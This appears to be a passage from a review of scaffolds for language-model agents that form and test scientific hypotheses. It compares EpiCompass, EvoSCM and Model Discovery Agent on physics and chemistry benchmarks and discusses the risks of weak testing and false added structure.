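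In the logs, the agent gave entirely new hypotheses an average starting probability of 0.35, compared with 0.70 for refinements of earlier ones and 0.81 for mergers. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say that these hypotheses may have deserved their high ratings, or that the agent may not have tested them severely enough. Weak testing would be a serious problem for an agent that started with the wrong class of hypothesis, because a refinement can keep the form of the earlier hypothesis and start with a high probability.

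### Recording gaps as well as beliefs

Yu and colleagues' scaffold, EpiCompass, adds a record of what remains unexplained. It arranges hypotheses in a tree and labels each experiment as supporting, conflicting with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, the language model writes four candidates and chooses one based on how well it fits the evidence and how novel its direction is. Before finishing, the agent reviews the whole tree and may revise its answer or run more experiments.

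Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass with three language models on three benchmarks, comparing it in each case with the best of three other scaffolds. EpiCompass reduced prediction error on DiscoverPhysics by up to 94.1%, and raised accuracy by up to 21.0% on the enzyme reactions and 19.9% on NewtonBench. These percentages are relative, so a 21% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 60%. One of the other scaffolds also sampled four candidates at a time, so extra candidates alone are unlikely to explain the improvement.

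It is less clear that EpiCompass leads agents to new classes of hypothesis. Yu and colleagues sorted the failures of a simple agent and found that searching too narrowly was the most common error on the enzyme reactions. But the benefits of EpiCompass they emphasise are fewer unsupported claims and fewer failures to revise a belief after recognising a conflict. An agent could improve in both ways just by handling familiar hypotheses better.

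### How much a scaffold can add

These gains are consistent with the small effect of scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues found, because neither scaffold they compared added models when predictions failed. In Murphy's chemistry tests, with the same language model, an additional third of all runs passed when the agent could add models in this way.

The size of the gain may depend on the model. On DiscoverPhysics, EvoSCM helped GPT-5.5 far more than it helped the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, Takahara and Mizoguchi found that more capable models used the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol more fully, but they measured how agents used the protocol, not how often the agents were right.

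Model Discovery Agent did much better than language models that predicted results directly from the same data, but some of the benefit comes from numerical tools. Murphy notes that the agent also had fitting and simulation code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of writing explicit models.

### Hidden sources and hidden differences

No published result shows that any of these scaffolds solves three_species or dark_matter. The closest evidence comes from two small tests in which Murphy used the older Claude Opus 4.7 to write models.

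In the first test, the agent measured the strength of a signal at points on a plane that contained three hidden sources. The language model wrote programs with one, two and three sources, and as data accumulated, nearly all the probability moved to the correct number, three. Unlike in dark_matter, the agent did not have to suspect that anything was hidden, because the task was to find sources. The programs also assumed, correctly, that all the sources had the same strength.

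In this test, choosing measurements by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. When Murphy changed the rule to target the sources' positions as well as their number, the agent concentrated its measurements beside one suspected source and did worse than with random measurements.

The second test concerned differences between individuals. Six students answered six questions, and the true model gave each student an ability and each question its own difficulty and sharpness. The language model proposed models of this kind, but with only eight yes-or-no answers, most of the probability stayed on a model with a single success rate for everyone. This was reasonable given so little data, but it shows that a system can propose the right class of model and still favour a uniform one.

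Murphy then simulated 16 students and 12 questions with two hidden skills, mathematics and English. As the number of answers grew, the probability moved to the correct two-skill model. Murphy had supplied the five candidate models, so the agent only had to choose among them. Each answer also came with a student number and a question number.

### The risk of false structure

A scaffold that prompts for new structure whenever predictions fail may also add structure that does not exist. The neuron tests could not measure this risk, because all six neurons had an extra mechanism. The language model was allowed to propose nothing if the standard model was adequate, but an agent that always added a mechanism would never have been wrong to do so. A neuron without one would have served as a control, as LongChang's ordinary room did.

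The chemistry results contain a clear example of false structure. For a reaction with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, Model Discovery Agent found the true law but multiplied it by three extra factors, for a second substrate, the product and the acidity, none of which affects the rate of that reaction. The resulting law still passed, with an error of 0.033 against a limit of 0.05.

The penalty for extra parameters is modest when data are scarce. If each of the three factors has one constant, adding all three to a law fitted to 15 measurements raises the law's probability whenever the squared error falls by more than 42%. With many candidate laws, a reduction of that size can occur by chance. The agent could test a suspect factor with little extra work by changing only that input, for example by measuring the same mixture at two levels of acidity.

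A wider pool of models did not always contain the right form either. In another reaction, the true rate was a simple power of the substrate's concentration. Model Discovery Agent submitted a law that levels off at high concentrations and failed, with an error of 0.115. LLM-AutoSciLab submitted a power law and passed. Its formula gave almost no weight to the inhibitor, the second substrate or the product, but included a slight dependence on temperature that the true law lacks.
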